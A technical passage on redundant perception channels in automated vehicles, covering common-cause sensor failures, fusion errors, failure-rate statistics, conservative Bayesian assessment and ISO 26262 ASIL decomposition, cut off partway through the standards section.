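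Cao and colleagues measured how often their lidar detector found objects that the camera detector missed. It found 72% of them within 10 metres of the car, but only 24% beyond 50 metres. These figures reflect the detectors' mistakes as well as the sensors' limits, but they show that the two detectors missed many of the same objects even though their sensors work on different physical principles.

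Two sensors can also fail together without sharing a weakness. Suppose a camera misses 5% of pedestrians in the dark and 0.1% in daylight, while a radar misses 10% of pedestrians beside parked cars and 0.5% elsewhere. Suppose also that 20% of encounters happen in the dark and 20% beside parked cars. If darkness and parked cars are unrelated, and the sensors fail independently in each combination of conditions, both sensors miss the same pedestrian in about 2.6 of every 10,000 encounters. If half of the encounters in the dark happen beside parked cars, the figure rises to 5.4, because the conditions that are difficult for each sensor coincide more often.

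### Separate channels and fusion

A car can use several kinds of sensor in two ways. Each can belong to a channel that detects hazards by itself and can trigger or request braking. Or the car can use *sensor fusion*, which combines the sensors' data into one picture of the scene, and make decisions from that picture.

*High-level* fusion combines the lists of objects that each sensor's software has found. *Low-level* fusion combines the raw data, and *mid-level* fusion combines features such as colours or outlines before any software has recognised an object.

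Fusion improves average performance because weak evidence from two sensors can add up. Suppose a pedestrian is present in 1% of scenes, and in one scene the evidence from each sensor alone makes a pedestrian 40% likely. If each sensor had its own channel that braked only above 50%, neither would brake. A fused system would brake, because the combined evidence makes a pedestrian 98% likely if the two pieces of evidence are independent given whether a pedestrian is present. A fused system can also use the camera to identify the type of object and the lidar to measure its distance.

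The same mixing weakens the claim that the channels are separate. A network trained on three sensors may rely on all of them, and with one missing it receives inputs unlike its training data. Weast writes that a single fused channel probably cannot handle mud on a camera lens or large metal plates on the road, which can produce misleading radar echoes. *Redundant Perception and State Estimation for Reliable Autonomous Racing* (2018) similarly states that existing fusion methods improve accuracy but provide no redundancy when a sensor fails. The paper's driverless racing car therefore uses lidar and camera separately to estimate both the colour and position of track markers.

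Even a small exchange of data can create a dependence. *Near-field Perception for Low-Speed Vehicle Automation using Surround-view Fisheye Cameras* (2021) gives the example of a network that estimates depth and a separate geometric method that maps the surroundings. If the geometric method starts from the network's depth estimates, the developer can no longer count the network as a backup for the geometric method. Both methods probably also use the same video.

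*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes a Munich test car that comes closer to full separation. Its monitor has its own computer, its own lidar low on the front of the car, and the authority to brake. The low lidar is there to detect objects close to the car that the main system's roof lidar can miss. The monitor still relies on the main system for the planned path, so if that path is wrong, it may check the wrong strip of road.

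### When fusion discards a correct detection

High-level fusion keeps each sensor's detections available for comparison, but the fusion rule can still discard the right one. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Multi-sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems*, tested openpilot, a driver-assistance system, in a simulator. In one run, a cyclist cut in 2.9 metres ahead of the car. The radar reported an object at 3.9 metres, but the camera software gave only 13.5% confidence that anything was there. Above very low speeds, openpilot ignored radar detections unless the camera's confidence exceeded 50%, so the fused output was "no vehicle ahead" and the car accelerated into the cyclist.

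To check whether fusion caused a crash, Zhong and colleagues repeated the run with a rule that always chose the sensor closest to the truth. They counted a fusion error if the car then avoided the collision, and found more than 150 such errors. A real car cannot use that rule because the truth isn't available to it, but the test shows that the sensors had supplied the information needed to avoid these collisions.

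Sensor damage can have similar effects. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) write that production systems such as Waymo's and Baidu's Apollo typically use fusion. They injected camera and lidar faults into Apollo in simulation and ran each scenario with and without the fault to find safety violations that the fault caused. More than 60% of these violations also occurred in tests with a real vehicle.

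### The Uber collision

The fatal 2018 Uber collision shows that detecting a pedestrian early is not enough to prevent a collision. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, but the software kept changing how it classified her.

Each time the software relabelled her, it disregarded her earlier positions when predicting her path. It relied instead on an assumption for the new type of object, for example that an unknown object was standing still or that a vehicle would continue along its lane, so it did not recognise that she was crossing. It did not place her in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact, and it then held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to suppress false alarms.

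More sensors would not have corrected this mistake, because all detections went through the same tracking software. A separate channel that tracked positions without using labels could have detected that something was moving into the car's path.

The car had a second braking system, built in by Volvo, but Uber switched it off during automated driving. Uber told investigators that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and that the brake module could not prioritise between two braking commands. In Volvo's later simulations, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and greatly reduced the impact speed in the other three. A developer who adds a separate channel therefore has to make sure it can work while the main system is running.

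### BMW's three channels

BMW uses both fusion and separate channels. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety framework for BMW's first Level 3 system, which lets the driver look away from the road in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres per hour. The driver must take over when prompted.

In the main example, a vehicle has stopped between two lanes. The car ahead steers around it, and the automated car suddenly has to react. The target is at most five failures in 10 million such encounters, and demonstrating this directly would take about two million successful trials.

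The design therefore has three channels, one each for camera, lidar and radar. Each channel tracks objects, checks their distance and can request emergency braking. The car brakes if at least two channels request it. A separate *comfort channel* handles normal driving, and the emergency function acts only if that channel's response is insufficient. In the production car, the comfort channel fuses data from all the sensors. If at least two of the single-sensor checks find a violation, the car switches to a safe fallback path.

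Each channel has its own neural network, trained on a separate data set collected on the road. The framework also requires developers to check the training and evaluation tools for errors, since a fault in a shared tool could affect all three networks. Separate data is more promising here than in the earlier image experiments because the sensors differ too. But the paper's examples are simplified and their numbers are illustrative, so they are not evidence of how often BMW's channels fail together. The first calculation for the 2-out-of-3 vote assumes that the channels fail independently.

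Werling and colleagues describe a case where this assumption fails. Radar and lidar software can both have trouble separating a stationary object, such as the stopped vehicle in their main example, from the background. If both channels miss the vehicle, the vote fails even when the camera detects it. The reliability of a 2-out-of-3 system therefore depends heavily on its most strongly correlated pair. The framework addresses this by estimating each channel's performance on stationary objects specifically, instead of averaging over all objects.

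### Mobileye's two channels

Mobileye uses the split that Weast proposed, with cameras in one channel and radar and lidar in the other. Mobileye's *AV safety demands True Redundancy* explains that each channel builds its own model of the surroundings. The camera channel is the "backbone" of the complete car and the radar-lidar channel is the backup. To show that each can drive alone, Mobileye has run one fleet of test cars with only cameras and another with only radar and lidar.

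If either channel can trigger braking, this arrangement handles the stationary vehicle better than BMW's, because a weakness common to radar and lidar affects only one of the two channels. It also produces more false alarms. Weast considers unnecessary braking uncomfortable but not dangerous as long as the drivers behind keep a safe distance. BMW has a separate safety requirement against unnecessary braking, which is one reason it uses a two-channel majority. A developer who expects close traffic behind the car has good reason to use BMW's approach.

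According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, a separate sensor channel needs tens of thousands of hours of validation data, while a system that fuses sensors early needs hundreds of millions of hours after each software update. This comparison holds only if the channels rarely fail together. Testing each channel in a separate fleet cannot show this because the fleets encounter different hazards, so the developer has to run both channels in the same car and count the hazards that both miss.

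Mobileye has announced prototypes in Israel that combine both channels in one vehicle and could provide such data. Its blog post *Compound AI the framework powering scalable autonomy* still describes the different sensors as part of a set of independent paths. The company has also developed a radar meant to work without cameras or lidar. aeemobility's *Mobileye* reports that this radar makes half a million detections per second and can recognise stationary vehicles under a bridge, which is difficult for conventional radar.

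Even this design has no second channel for some tasks. Radar and lidar cannot detect the colour of a traffic light, so a car without cameras must get that information from another source, such as a radio signal from the light.

### The camera-only position

Tesla removed radar from new Model 3 and Model Y cars in North America in 2021 and has since relied mainly on cameras. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, argued in August 2025 that lidar and radar make driving less safe because the car has to choose between sensors when their readings conflict. Supporters of the camera-based approach also argue that people drive by sight, and that using one kind of sensor reduces cost and leaves fewer parts to calibrate.

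The openpilot collision shows that disagreement between sensors is a problem for fusion. It is less of a problem for a separate emergency channel, which can brake without confirmation from the cameras, although the channel will add false alarms.

For a safety case, the main drawback of using only cameras is that glare, fog and darkness can affect every version at once. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's driving software after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. Four crashes do not establish a failure rate or prove that radar would have helped. But a camera-only developer has no second kind of sensor to justify multiplying the versions' failure probabilities, so it needs other evidence that the whole system rarely misses a hazard.

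### What different sensors still share

Possenti and colleagues sort sensor faults by cause into hardware, environmental, calibration, software and "synergistic" faults, which are combinations such as a cracked lens that lets in moisture. They consider it reasonable to assume that sensors fail independently in some isolated environmental conditions, such as low sun that blinds a camera but not a radar. That assumption is less reasonable for calibration, software and synergistic faults, which can mislead the whole system while each sensor seems to be working.

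Werling and colleagues point out that rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and also makes the road slippery. From 60 kilometres per hour, a car braking at 7 m/s² stops in about 20 metres, but one braking at 4 m/s² needs about 35. Late detection and weak braking therefore tend to occur together, and a calculation that treats them as independent underestimates the risk.

*Occlusion* affects every sensor mounted in roughly the same place. A van that hides a child from the camera usually hides her from the lidar too, and often from the radar. A sensor mounted elsewhere on the car may help more than a different kind of sensor in the same spot.

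A *calibration* error makes the software place objects in the wrong position. If a sensor's direction is off by one degree, an object 50 metres away appears almost a metre to the side, possibly outside the car's lane. Separate channels can have the same error if a workshop aligned all their sensors with one faulty reference.

*Timing* errors have a similar effect. The longest camera delay that Possenti and colleagues simulate is 0.8 seconds, in which a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 11 metres. If all channels take their time from one clock, a clock fault can affect them all. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,356 crossings of a junction without traffic lights. In about half of them, they added errors to the information that perception passes to the car's controls. Delays, shifts in direction and missed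 objects all significantly raised the odds of a collision. The study shows how harmful such errors are, whichever sensor they come from, but not how often they occur.

*Maps and labels* can introduce the same mistake into several channels. In BMW's example, the car estimates the position of its lane from a camera and from a map with satellite positioning. If all three channels use that estimate and it is wrong, they may all place the stopped vehicle outside the lane. Labels cause a similar problem if annotators mark objects only in the lidar data and copy the boxes to the camera images. A pedestrian they overlook is then missing from the labels for both networks.

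*Computing and power* are easier to trace. A shared power supply can stop every channel it feeds, just as a shared chip can.

*Unfamiliar objects* are a problem of interpretation. An overturned trailer may give a clear image and a strong radar echo, but both networks may have failed to learn that it is an obstacle. Different sensors help only if at least one channel brakes for any solid object in the car's path, whether or not it recognises the object.

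Possenti and colleagues have released software with 94 routines that add such faults to recorded data: 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. Engineers can use it to check whether a monitor detects a fault, but not to estimate joint failure rates, because it processes each sensor's recording separately and the researchers have not calibrated its severity levels against damaged sensors.

### Finding common causes for a camera and a radar

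Suppose a car brakes for a pedestrian if either a camera channel or a radar channel detects one. The camera is behind the windscreen and the radar is in the front bumper. The factor-screening method of Werling and colleagues can form the core of a search for common causes, which safety standards call dependent failure analysis:

1. Trace both paths from the pedestrian to the brakes and mark everything they share. In this car, that might be the power supply, the clock, the speed measurement, the brake controller and the labels.
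2. List the conditions that make each channel worse, such as darkness for the camera and nearby metal for the radar. Keep even weak effects if they act on both channels, as heavy rain does.
3. Use road data to find out which conditions occur together. People may step out between parked cars more often in the evening, for example.
4. Test combinations of these conditions on a track, with both sensors recording every run.
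5. Inject faults into the shared parts. Delay the clock signal, lower the supply voltage or enter a wrong speed, and check whether the car detects the problem.
6. Remove each common cause, add a monitor that makes the car slow down when it occurs, or include it in the failure estimate.

For the track test, the engineer could vary four factors: day or night, dry or rain, open road or parked cars, and a dummy pedestrian that moves or stands still. Running each of the 16 combinations six times would give 96 runs.

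Changing one factor at a time would be simpler but can miss important effects. Werling and colleagues demonstrate this with artificial data in which the angle of the other vehicle has no effect on a sensor's detection distance at low speed but a large effect at high speed. Starting from low speed, 100 runs that changed one factor at a time did not reveal the effect of the angle, while 96 runs with all the combinations did. Rain could similarly have little effect on the camera by day but a large one at night.

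The engineer should record the distance at which each channel first detects the dummy, as BMW does, not only whether it detects it. Two good channels may never both miss the dummy in 96 runs, but their detection distances can still reveal a dependence. The engineer subtracts each channel's average distance for each combination of conditions and compares what is left. If the camera and radar still tend to detect the dummy late in the same runs, with a correlation above roughly 0.2, they probably share a cause that is not on the list, perhaps an error in the common speed measurement or the dummy's position relative to a parked car.

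Different common causes of failure need different remedies. A second power supply removes one common cause, and a check on time stamps can detect another. Neither remedy helps when a pedestrian is hidden behind a parked van until the last moment. The car can drive more slowly past parked vehicles, but any remaining encounters of this kind should be counted in the estimate as failures of both channels.

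## Estimating the failure rate of the combined system

A developer who has removed as many common causes of failure as possible still has to estimate how often both channels will miss the same pedestrian. Tests measure each channel's failure rate separately. How to combine those rates depends on what the developer can justify assuming about how often the failures overlap, and when the target failure rate is very low, most of the uncertainty comes from that overlap.

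### How many tests a claim takes

Suppose a system fails on a share p of demands. The probability that it passes N independent demands in a row is (1 − p)ᴺ, which drops to 5% when N is about 3/p. A developer who sees no failures in

N = 3/p

demands can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p. This means that a system with a rate of p or more would pass such a test at most one time in 20. It does not mean that the rate is below p with a probability of 95%.

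For a target of one failure in 100 million demands, the rule of three requires 300 million test demands without a failure. If p is the target probability of failure per demand, one failure during the test raises the requirement from 3/p to 4.7/p demands, and two raise it to 6.3/p. The test demands must also occur in the same proportions as on the road, and someone has to judge each result correctly.

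*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* applies the rule to fatal accidents in Germany, where road traffic killed 3,046 people in 2019. Even under the paper's most favourable assumptions, showing directly that a car's perception is safe enough would take 1.5 trillion labelled images. Labelling them would cost €1.16 trillion, about a third of Germany's economic output in 2019.

### What independence would save

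If n channels fail independently, each of them only has to reach a failure rate of p^(1/n) for the whole system to reach p. Gottschalk and colleagues give the number of failure-free demands for each channel as

N = −ln(α/n) / p^(1/n),

where α is the permitted doubt, here 5%. They divide α by n because the claim about the system can be wrong if the claim about any one channel is wrong. With two channels and a target of 10⁻⁸, each channel has to reach 10⁻⁴, which takes 3.69 / 0.0001, or about 37,000 demands. With three channels it takes about 1,900 demands each. If both channels of a pair run in the same car, the same 37,000 demands can test both, so the developer needs about 8,000 times fewer demands than the 300 million for a direct test.

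The size of the reduction depends on what counts as one demand. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that two independent networks would reduce the 1.5 trillion images to 52 million. They calculated the reduction per kilometre but applied it to images taken ten metres apart. If each image counts as a demand, the same formula gives about 5 million. As with Weast's hours and seconds, neither figure means much unless the unit of demand matches how long a channel's failures last.

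### BMW's vote of three channels

In a simplified example from BMW's safety framework, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensor channels detect one. In 1,000 test encounters the channels miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. Werling and colleagues estimate each channel's failure probability as

(failures + 1) / (encounters + 2).

This is the average that results if the assessor starts by treating every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely and then takes the test results into account. A channel that has never failed therefore does not get an estimate of zero. The three estimates are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the channels fail independently, the vote fails with probability

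p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ = 11/1002² − 12/1002³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

BMW would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate by testing only the complete system, so the calculation reduces the number of encounters needed by a factor of about 100. Readers can check the calculation with the paper's fractions, but a later example misprints the channel estimates as 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0003. These values are ten times too low and would make the vote appear a hundred times more reliable.

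The figure of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ is an average, and a safety case usually needs an upper limit. Dividing the 5% doubt among the three channels, as Gottschalk and colleagues do, gives upper limits of about 0.4%, 0.6% and 0.8% for their failure probabilities. The limit for the vote is then about 10⁻⁴, nearly ten times the average. Testing the whole system to that limit would take about 29,000 failure-free encounters, so on this basis the reduction in testing is a factor of about 30.

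### What a small dependence does

Suppose one encounter in 10,000 involves something that defeats all three of BMW's channels. This adds 10⁻⁴ to the vote's failure probability, making it about ten times the calculated value. But there is a 90% chance that no such encounter occurs in the 1,000 tests, and the channel estimates would then be the same as if such encounters never happened.

The exact form of the earlier formula for two channels that each fail with probability p is

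p² + ρp(1 − p).

The table first applies this to two channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands. The last two columns show the failure rate each channel would need for the pair to reach 10⁻⁸, and how many failure-free demands would demonstrate that rate, if the developer somehow knew ρ.

| ρ | Both fail, if p = 0.001 | Improvement over one channel | Channel rate needed for 10⁻⁸ | Demands per channel |
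|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1,000 times | 1 in 10,000 | 37,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.000011 | 91 times | 1 in 1 million | 3.7 million |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 10 times | 1 in 10 million | 37 million |
| 0.6 | 0.0006 | 1.7 times | 1 in 60 million | 220 million |

At a correlation of 0.01, which Gottschalk and colleagues consider rare in nature, the developer needs a hundred times as many tests as it would if the channels were independent. Their own networks had correlations near 0.60 even when trained on separate images. At that level of correlation, testing the channels separately saves few tests compared with the 300 million demands needed to test the whole system.

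In BMW's example, a correlation of 0.01 between every pair of channels would raise the vote's failure probability from 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ to between 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ and 6.7 × 10⁻⁵. The exact figure depends on how often all three channels fail together, which the pairwise correlations do not determine.

### Why counting joint failures does not help

Measuring the overlap instead of assuming it takes as much testing as measuring the failure rate of the whole 1-out-of-2 system, because the system fails exactly when both channels do. The same zero-failure rule applies, so the developer needs 300 million demands without a joint failure to show that the joint rate is below 10⁻⁸.

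Estimating the correlation leads to the same number. After N demands, the uncertainty in ρ is about z/√N, where z is 1.645 for a one-sided 95% limit. As explained earlier, ρ must be no larger than one channel's failure rate, which is √p for a system target of p. Gottschalk and colleagues therefore find that the developer needs

N = z²/p

demands even if the true correlation is zero. For a target of 10⁻⁸ this is about 270 million. The approximation behind the formula is poor for rare failures, but the zero-failure rule confirms the order of magnitude.

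Examining only the demands on which channel A fails does not reduce the testing needed either. If A fails once in 10,000 demands, channel B must fail on no more than one in 10,000 of A's failures. Showing this requires 30,000 failures of A, or 300 million demands. A developer can provoke failures faster on a test track or in simulation, but must then show that they resemble failures on the road.

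A developer who wants to test less therefore needs to know something else about the channels, such as what causes them to fail, how they were built, or how simple one of them is.

### Splitting the data by cause

If engineers can name a common cause, Werling and colleagues recommend splitting the test data by it and estimating each channel's failure probability separately in each part. Suppose a car brakes if either its camera or its lidar detects a pedestrian, and that 100 of 1,000 test encounters happen in heavy rain. The camera misses one pedestrian in the 900 dry encounters and four in the rain. The lidar misses none in the dry encounters and three in the rain.

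Ignoring the weather, the two estimates are 6/1002 and 4/1002, and their product is 2.4 × 10⁻⁵. With the data split, the joint estimate is

0.9 × (2/902 × 1/902) + 0.1 × (5/102 × 4/102) ≈ 1.9 × 10⁻⁴,

which is eight times as high. Almost all of it comes from the rain.

This method corrects for rain but still assumes that the channels fail independently within each kind of weather. Splitting the encounters further soon leaves too few in each group for a useful estimate. If neither channel failed in any of the 1,000 encounters, the estimated joint failure rate without a split would be 1/1002², or about one in a million. Dividing the same encounters into ten equal groups would raise it to 1/102², almost a hundred times as high, only because each group is smaller. An engineer should therefore split only by causes that tests or physics give a reason to suspect.

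### Beta factors

A *beta-factor model* describes all common causes with a single number, β, the share of each channel's failures that also affect the other channel. For two channels with failure probability p, the joint failure probability is

βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With p = 0.001 and β = 5%, both channels fail about 51 times in a million demands instead of once. When failures are rare, β has almost the same effect as ρ, so engineers using the model still need to know the correlation. But β is easier for them to discuss. A sensor specialist can challenge the claim that one in 20 of the radar's misses has a cause that also defeats the camera.

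Such parameters are hard to estimate in practice because failures are rare, as Werling and colleagues point out. If one channel has failed ten times and the other has never failed with it, the 95% upper limit for β is still 26%. Engineers who duplicate hardware can choose β using checklists and decades of records from similar equipment. Developers of road perception systems have no comparable records, and the high correlations between networks suggest that values of a few percent, common for hardware, would be too optimistic for two networks that share a camera.

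### Bayesian networks

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with arrows from causes to effects and a probability distribution for each quantity given its causes. BMW uses one to combine the channels with everything else that affects a collision, such as the car's speed and the position of the other vehicle. Arrows from rain to both detection distance and road grip, for example, represent the link between late detection and weak braking described earlier.

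Werling and colleagues estimate the risk by drawing random encounters from the network. In the example of the vehicle stopped between two lanes, 100,000 draws gave a probability of (5.6 ± 1.1) × 10⁻⁵ for an injury at or above the second of three severity levels. Such an encounter happens about once in 50 hours of driving, so the estimated rate is roughly one such injury per million hours. That is about ten times the total rate the example allowed.

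The draws also showed that the risk came from higher speeds, at which all three channels detected the vehicle later and the car needed more distance to stop. Lowering the maximum speed would have made the product much less useful, so the designers instead limited how much faster the car may drive than traffic in the neighbouring lane. They could not have found this solution by multiplying the three channels' failure rates.

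The margin of plus or minus 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ covers only the randomness of the simulation, not the possibility that the network is missing an arrow. If nobody thinks of a cause that affects both the camera and the lidar, the network treats their remaining failures as independent, and more draws will narrow the margin without correcting the error. An assessor should therefore spend more time looking for missing arrows than making the estimate more precise.

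### Conservative Bayesian inference

A Bayesian assessor starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution describing their beliefs about the failure rate before testing, and updates it with the test results. If testing produces few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and hardly anyone can justify a complete distribution. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only a belief they can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the system meets its design goal", and calculates the most pessimistic conclusion that any prior consistent with this belief could produce.

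Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, worked this out for self-driving cars. Let θ be the prior confidence that the failure rate is no higher than a goal ε, and let p be the less demanding rate that the developer wants to claim with confidence c. If the test has no failures, the worst prior places probability θ at ε and the rest just above p, where the test has most difficulty telling a bad system from a good one. The number of failure-free miles needed is then approximately

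n = ln[ c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ) ] / (p − ε).

In one example, a developer claims that a self-driving car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers did in the United States in 2013, and the design goal is a rate 100 times lower. The classical rule requires 275 million miles without a death to support the claim. The conservative method requires 69 million if prior confidence that the car meets the design goal is 90%, and 476 million if it is 10%, so it can require the developer to do more testing than the classical rule does.

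The same formula can apply to joint failures of two channels. For a claim of 10⁻⁸ and a goal of 10⁻¹⁰, 90% prior confidence that the goal is met reduces the requirement from 300 million demands to about 75 million, while 50% gives no reduction. Prior evidence about the design can therefore reduce the required testing by a factor of four in this example, whereas assuming independence reduced it by a factor of thousands.

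#### Where the prior confidence comes from

If θ is as high as the confidence the developer wants to claim, the formula requires no testing, so the claim depends entirely on the reasons for θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest that high confidence could come from a relatively simple safety channel without machine learning, which engineers can verify with conventional methods. A developer who sets θ to 90% only because two networks use different sensors has included the assumption that they fail independently in the prior, without adding any evidence for it.

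Bloomfield and Rushby describe how strong prior evidence about conventional software lets assessors predict a longer failure-free period from the same amount of testing. With no other information, a system that has run for n hours without failing has about an even chance of running for another n. If assessors have examined the design carefully and are 95% confident that it has no faults, they can expect about 10n more hours without a failure. Ten thousand hours of testing could then support the first 100,000 hours of use by a small fleet, and that experience could support a larger fleet. This approach, known as *bootstrapping*, exposes early users to more risk than later ones, but Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the early risk is acceptable if the prior confidence is justified. Nobody can examine a neural network's design closely enough to reach that confidence.

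#### What can undo the saving

A conservative prior greatly increases the testing needed after a failure. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a single death raises the required test mileage to 3.9 billion miles, more than three times the figure under a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely. The method also cannot support any claim stronger than the original goal, however long the test.

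Retraining a model also creates a need for new evidence. Suppose an old version has driven the 69 million miles, and the developer is 99% confident that a new version is at least as safe. The new version then needs about 19 million more miles to support the same claim. If the developer is only 80% confident, the new version needs about 170 million, which is more than it would need if the assessor ignored the old version and had the original 90% confidence in the new one. A developer who retrains one channel every month is unlikely to drive that many miles between updates.

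A cautious prior can still make the result too optimistic if it was chosen for a different measure. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst prior for one measure, such as the expected failure rate, is not the worst for another, such as the confidence that the rate is below a limit. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive worst cases for a third measure, the probability that the software will run without failure in future.

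The records can also be too coarse. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can stop a car's planned manoeuvre. In their example, it makes 50,000 decisions, of which two are false alarms and two are missed hazards. If the log records only that there were four failures, the assessor doesn't know how many were missed hazards. They show that even when assessors try to use such data cautiously, their claims can be dangerously optimistic. A developer who wants to estimate joint failures should therefore record every channel's output at every demand, not only whether the voter was right.

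Classifying each decision can also be difficult. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, braking may or may not have been necessary. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, usually in simulation, and errors in the simulation become errors in the failure count. Successive decisions, like successive video frames, are also far from independent.

### A channel that may be perfect

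If the second channel is so simple that it might have no faults, assessors can multiply two probabilities without assuming that failures are independent. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, developed this argument from a problem at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. One system had about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults, and its target was at most one failure in 1,000 demands. The other was hard-wired and simple enough that it might have no design faults.

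Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. B is *perfect* if it would never fail to act when needed, however long it operated. It need not be flawless in other respects. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and q_B the probability that B is not perfect. In a 1-out-of-2 system, both channels have to fail for the system to fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Therefore

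P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × q_B.

The multiplication is valid because whether A fails depends on the demand, but whether B contains a fault does not. If A fails, the demand is probably a hard one, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. That makes B more likely to fail if it has a fault, but no more likely to have one. The bound already allows for the worst case by assuming that an imperfect B fails every time A does.

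This reasoning does not hold for two fallible channels, because their joint failure probability includes the covariance of their difficulty functions, which the developer would also have to know. If B is possibly perfect, A fails on one in 1,000 demands, and the probability that B is imperfect is 1%, then the joint failure probability is at most 10⁻⁵, whatever the covariance. The true value may be much lower, since an imperfect B would probably still work on many of the demands on which A fails.

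#### Doubts that affect both channels

In practice nobody knows p_A or q_B exactly, and an assessor's beliefs about them can depend on each other. If A fails in a way that suggests the engineers misunderstood the requirements, the assessor should also trust B less. Littlewood and Rushby handle this by reserving a probability C for mistakes common to both channels and assuming that the system always fails if there is one:

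P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B,

where P_A and P_B are the assessor's own estimates of p_A and q_B. With C = 10⁻⁵, P_A = 10⁻³ and P_B = 10⁻², the result is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. If demands occur once in 50 hours, that is about four failures in 10 million hours.

The combined system's claimed failure rate cannot be lower than C. Even if P_A and P_B were both 10⁻⁴, their product of 10⁻⁸ would add little to a C of 10⁻⁵. British nuclear practice advises against claiming less than 10⁻⁵ for common-cause faults, because some doubt about the requirements always remains. A carmaker that wants to claim 10⁻⁸ would have to justify a far smaller C than Littlewood and Rushby chose for their example.

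One of their examples shows why such doubts are reasonable. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used the one rated healthier, which could not send its commands. The warning system ignored the alarm from a separate fuel-level monitor unless both computers had failed, so wrongly rating one computer as healthy disabled both the control and the warning.

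In *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, Littlewood and Povyakalo treat the assessor's uncertainty without assuming that beliefs about the two channels are independent. They multiply the claimed bounds and add the doubts. An assessor who is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴, and 90% confident that q_B is below 10⁻⁴, can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. This leaves a 15% doubt about a bound that looks like the one a carmaker wants, and if the doubt is justified, the rule gives no limit on how high the failure probability could be.

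An assessor may also not need perfection. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues replace it with "quasi-perfection", a failure probability so small that a failure is very unlikely during the whole life of a fleet. This is easier to defend than a claim of no faults, though it still requires a very simple channel.

### Why a neural network can rarely be that channel

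Evidence that a channel is perfect includes a precise specification of what it must do, a proof that the program meets it, and tests without a single failure. If the final tests reveal one failure, the claim is lost, and Littlewood and Rushby hold that the developer must then replace the whole channel. An image network does not meet this standard, because it lacks the precise specification that a proof requires and its developers already know that it makes some errors. Those known errors make q_B equal to 1, so the bound becomes p_A, which gives no credit for the second channel.

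A very small network with a few numerical inputs could be an exception, if a computer can check its output against an exact rule over the whole range of inputs. But if such a rule exists, ordinary software can often apply it directly.

A possibly perfect channel therefore normally has to be conventional software with a narrow task. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a drone that is safe as long as it stays within a fixed part of the airspace. An ordinary navigation system can check its position, and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back, however badly the AI flying it behaves. For a car, the closest equivalent is a simple function that brakes for any solid object in its path. Littlewood and Rushby's definition covers the whole channel, including its sensors, so a perfect program is not enough if the radar cannot distinguish a pedestrian from the guardrail behind her.

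Such a guard usually covers only some hazards. Suppose that it handles 90% of dangerous encounters and has a 1% probability of being imperfect for those, while the main network fails once in 1,000 encounters of either kind. The bound for the system is

0.9 × 0.001 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.001 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁴.

More than 90% of the combined system's failure rate comes from encounters the guard does not cover, so a better proof of the guard's software would hardly lower it. If the network is weakest in those encounters, the failure rate is even higher.

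The guard can also cause harm by braking when there is no hazard. Littlewood and Rushby analyse these false alarms separately and add the risk they create to the risk from missed demands. Making the guard brake for more kinds of object increases its coverage but also its false alarms. Restricting where the vehicle drives avoids this conflict. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that an autonomous shuttle bus could run on a separate track, where a simple guard can cover nearly everything that might be in the way.

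## What ISO/PAS 8800 and other standards ask for

Under ISO 26262, developers can get credit for redundancy without estimating how often the software fails. They assign each hazard an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) based on how often the dangerous situation arises, how well people can control it and how severe the injuries would be.

According to Werling and colleagues, software has no failure rates in this scheme because engineers have no generally accepted statistical method for validating software reliability. Standards therefore rely on development methods that have worked in past projects.

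### How ASIL decomposition works

In ASIL decomposition, a developer replaces one safety requirement with two redundant ones, each sufficient on its own, and gives them lower levels. ISO 26262 permits these pairs:

| Original level | Permitted pairs |
|---|---|
| D | C and A, B and B, or D and QM |
| C | B and A, or C and QM |
| B | A and A, or B and QM |
| A | A and QM |

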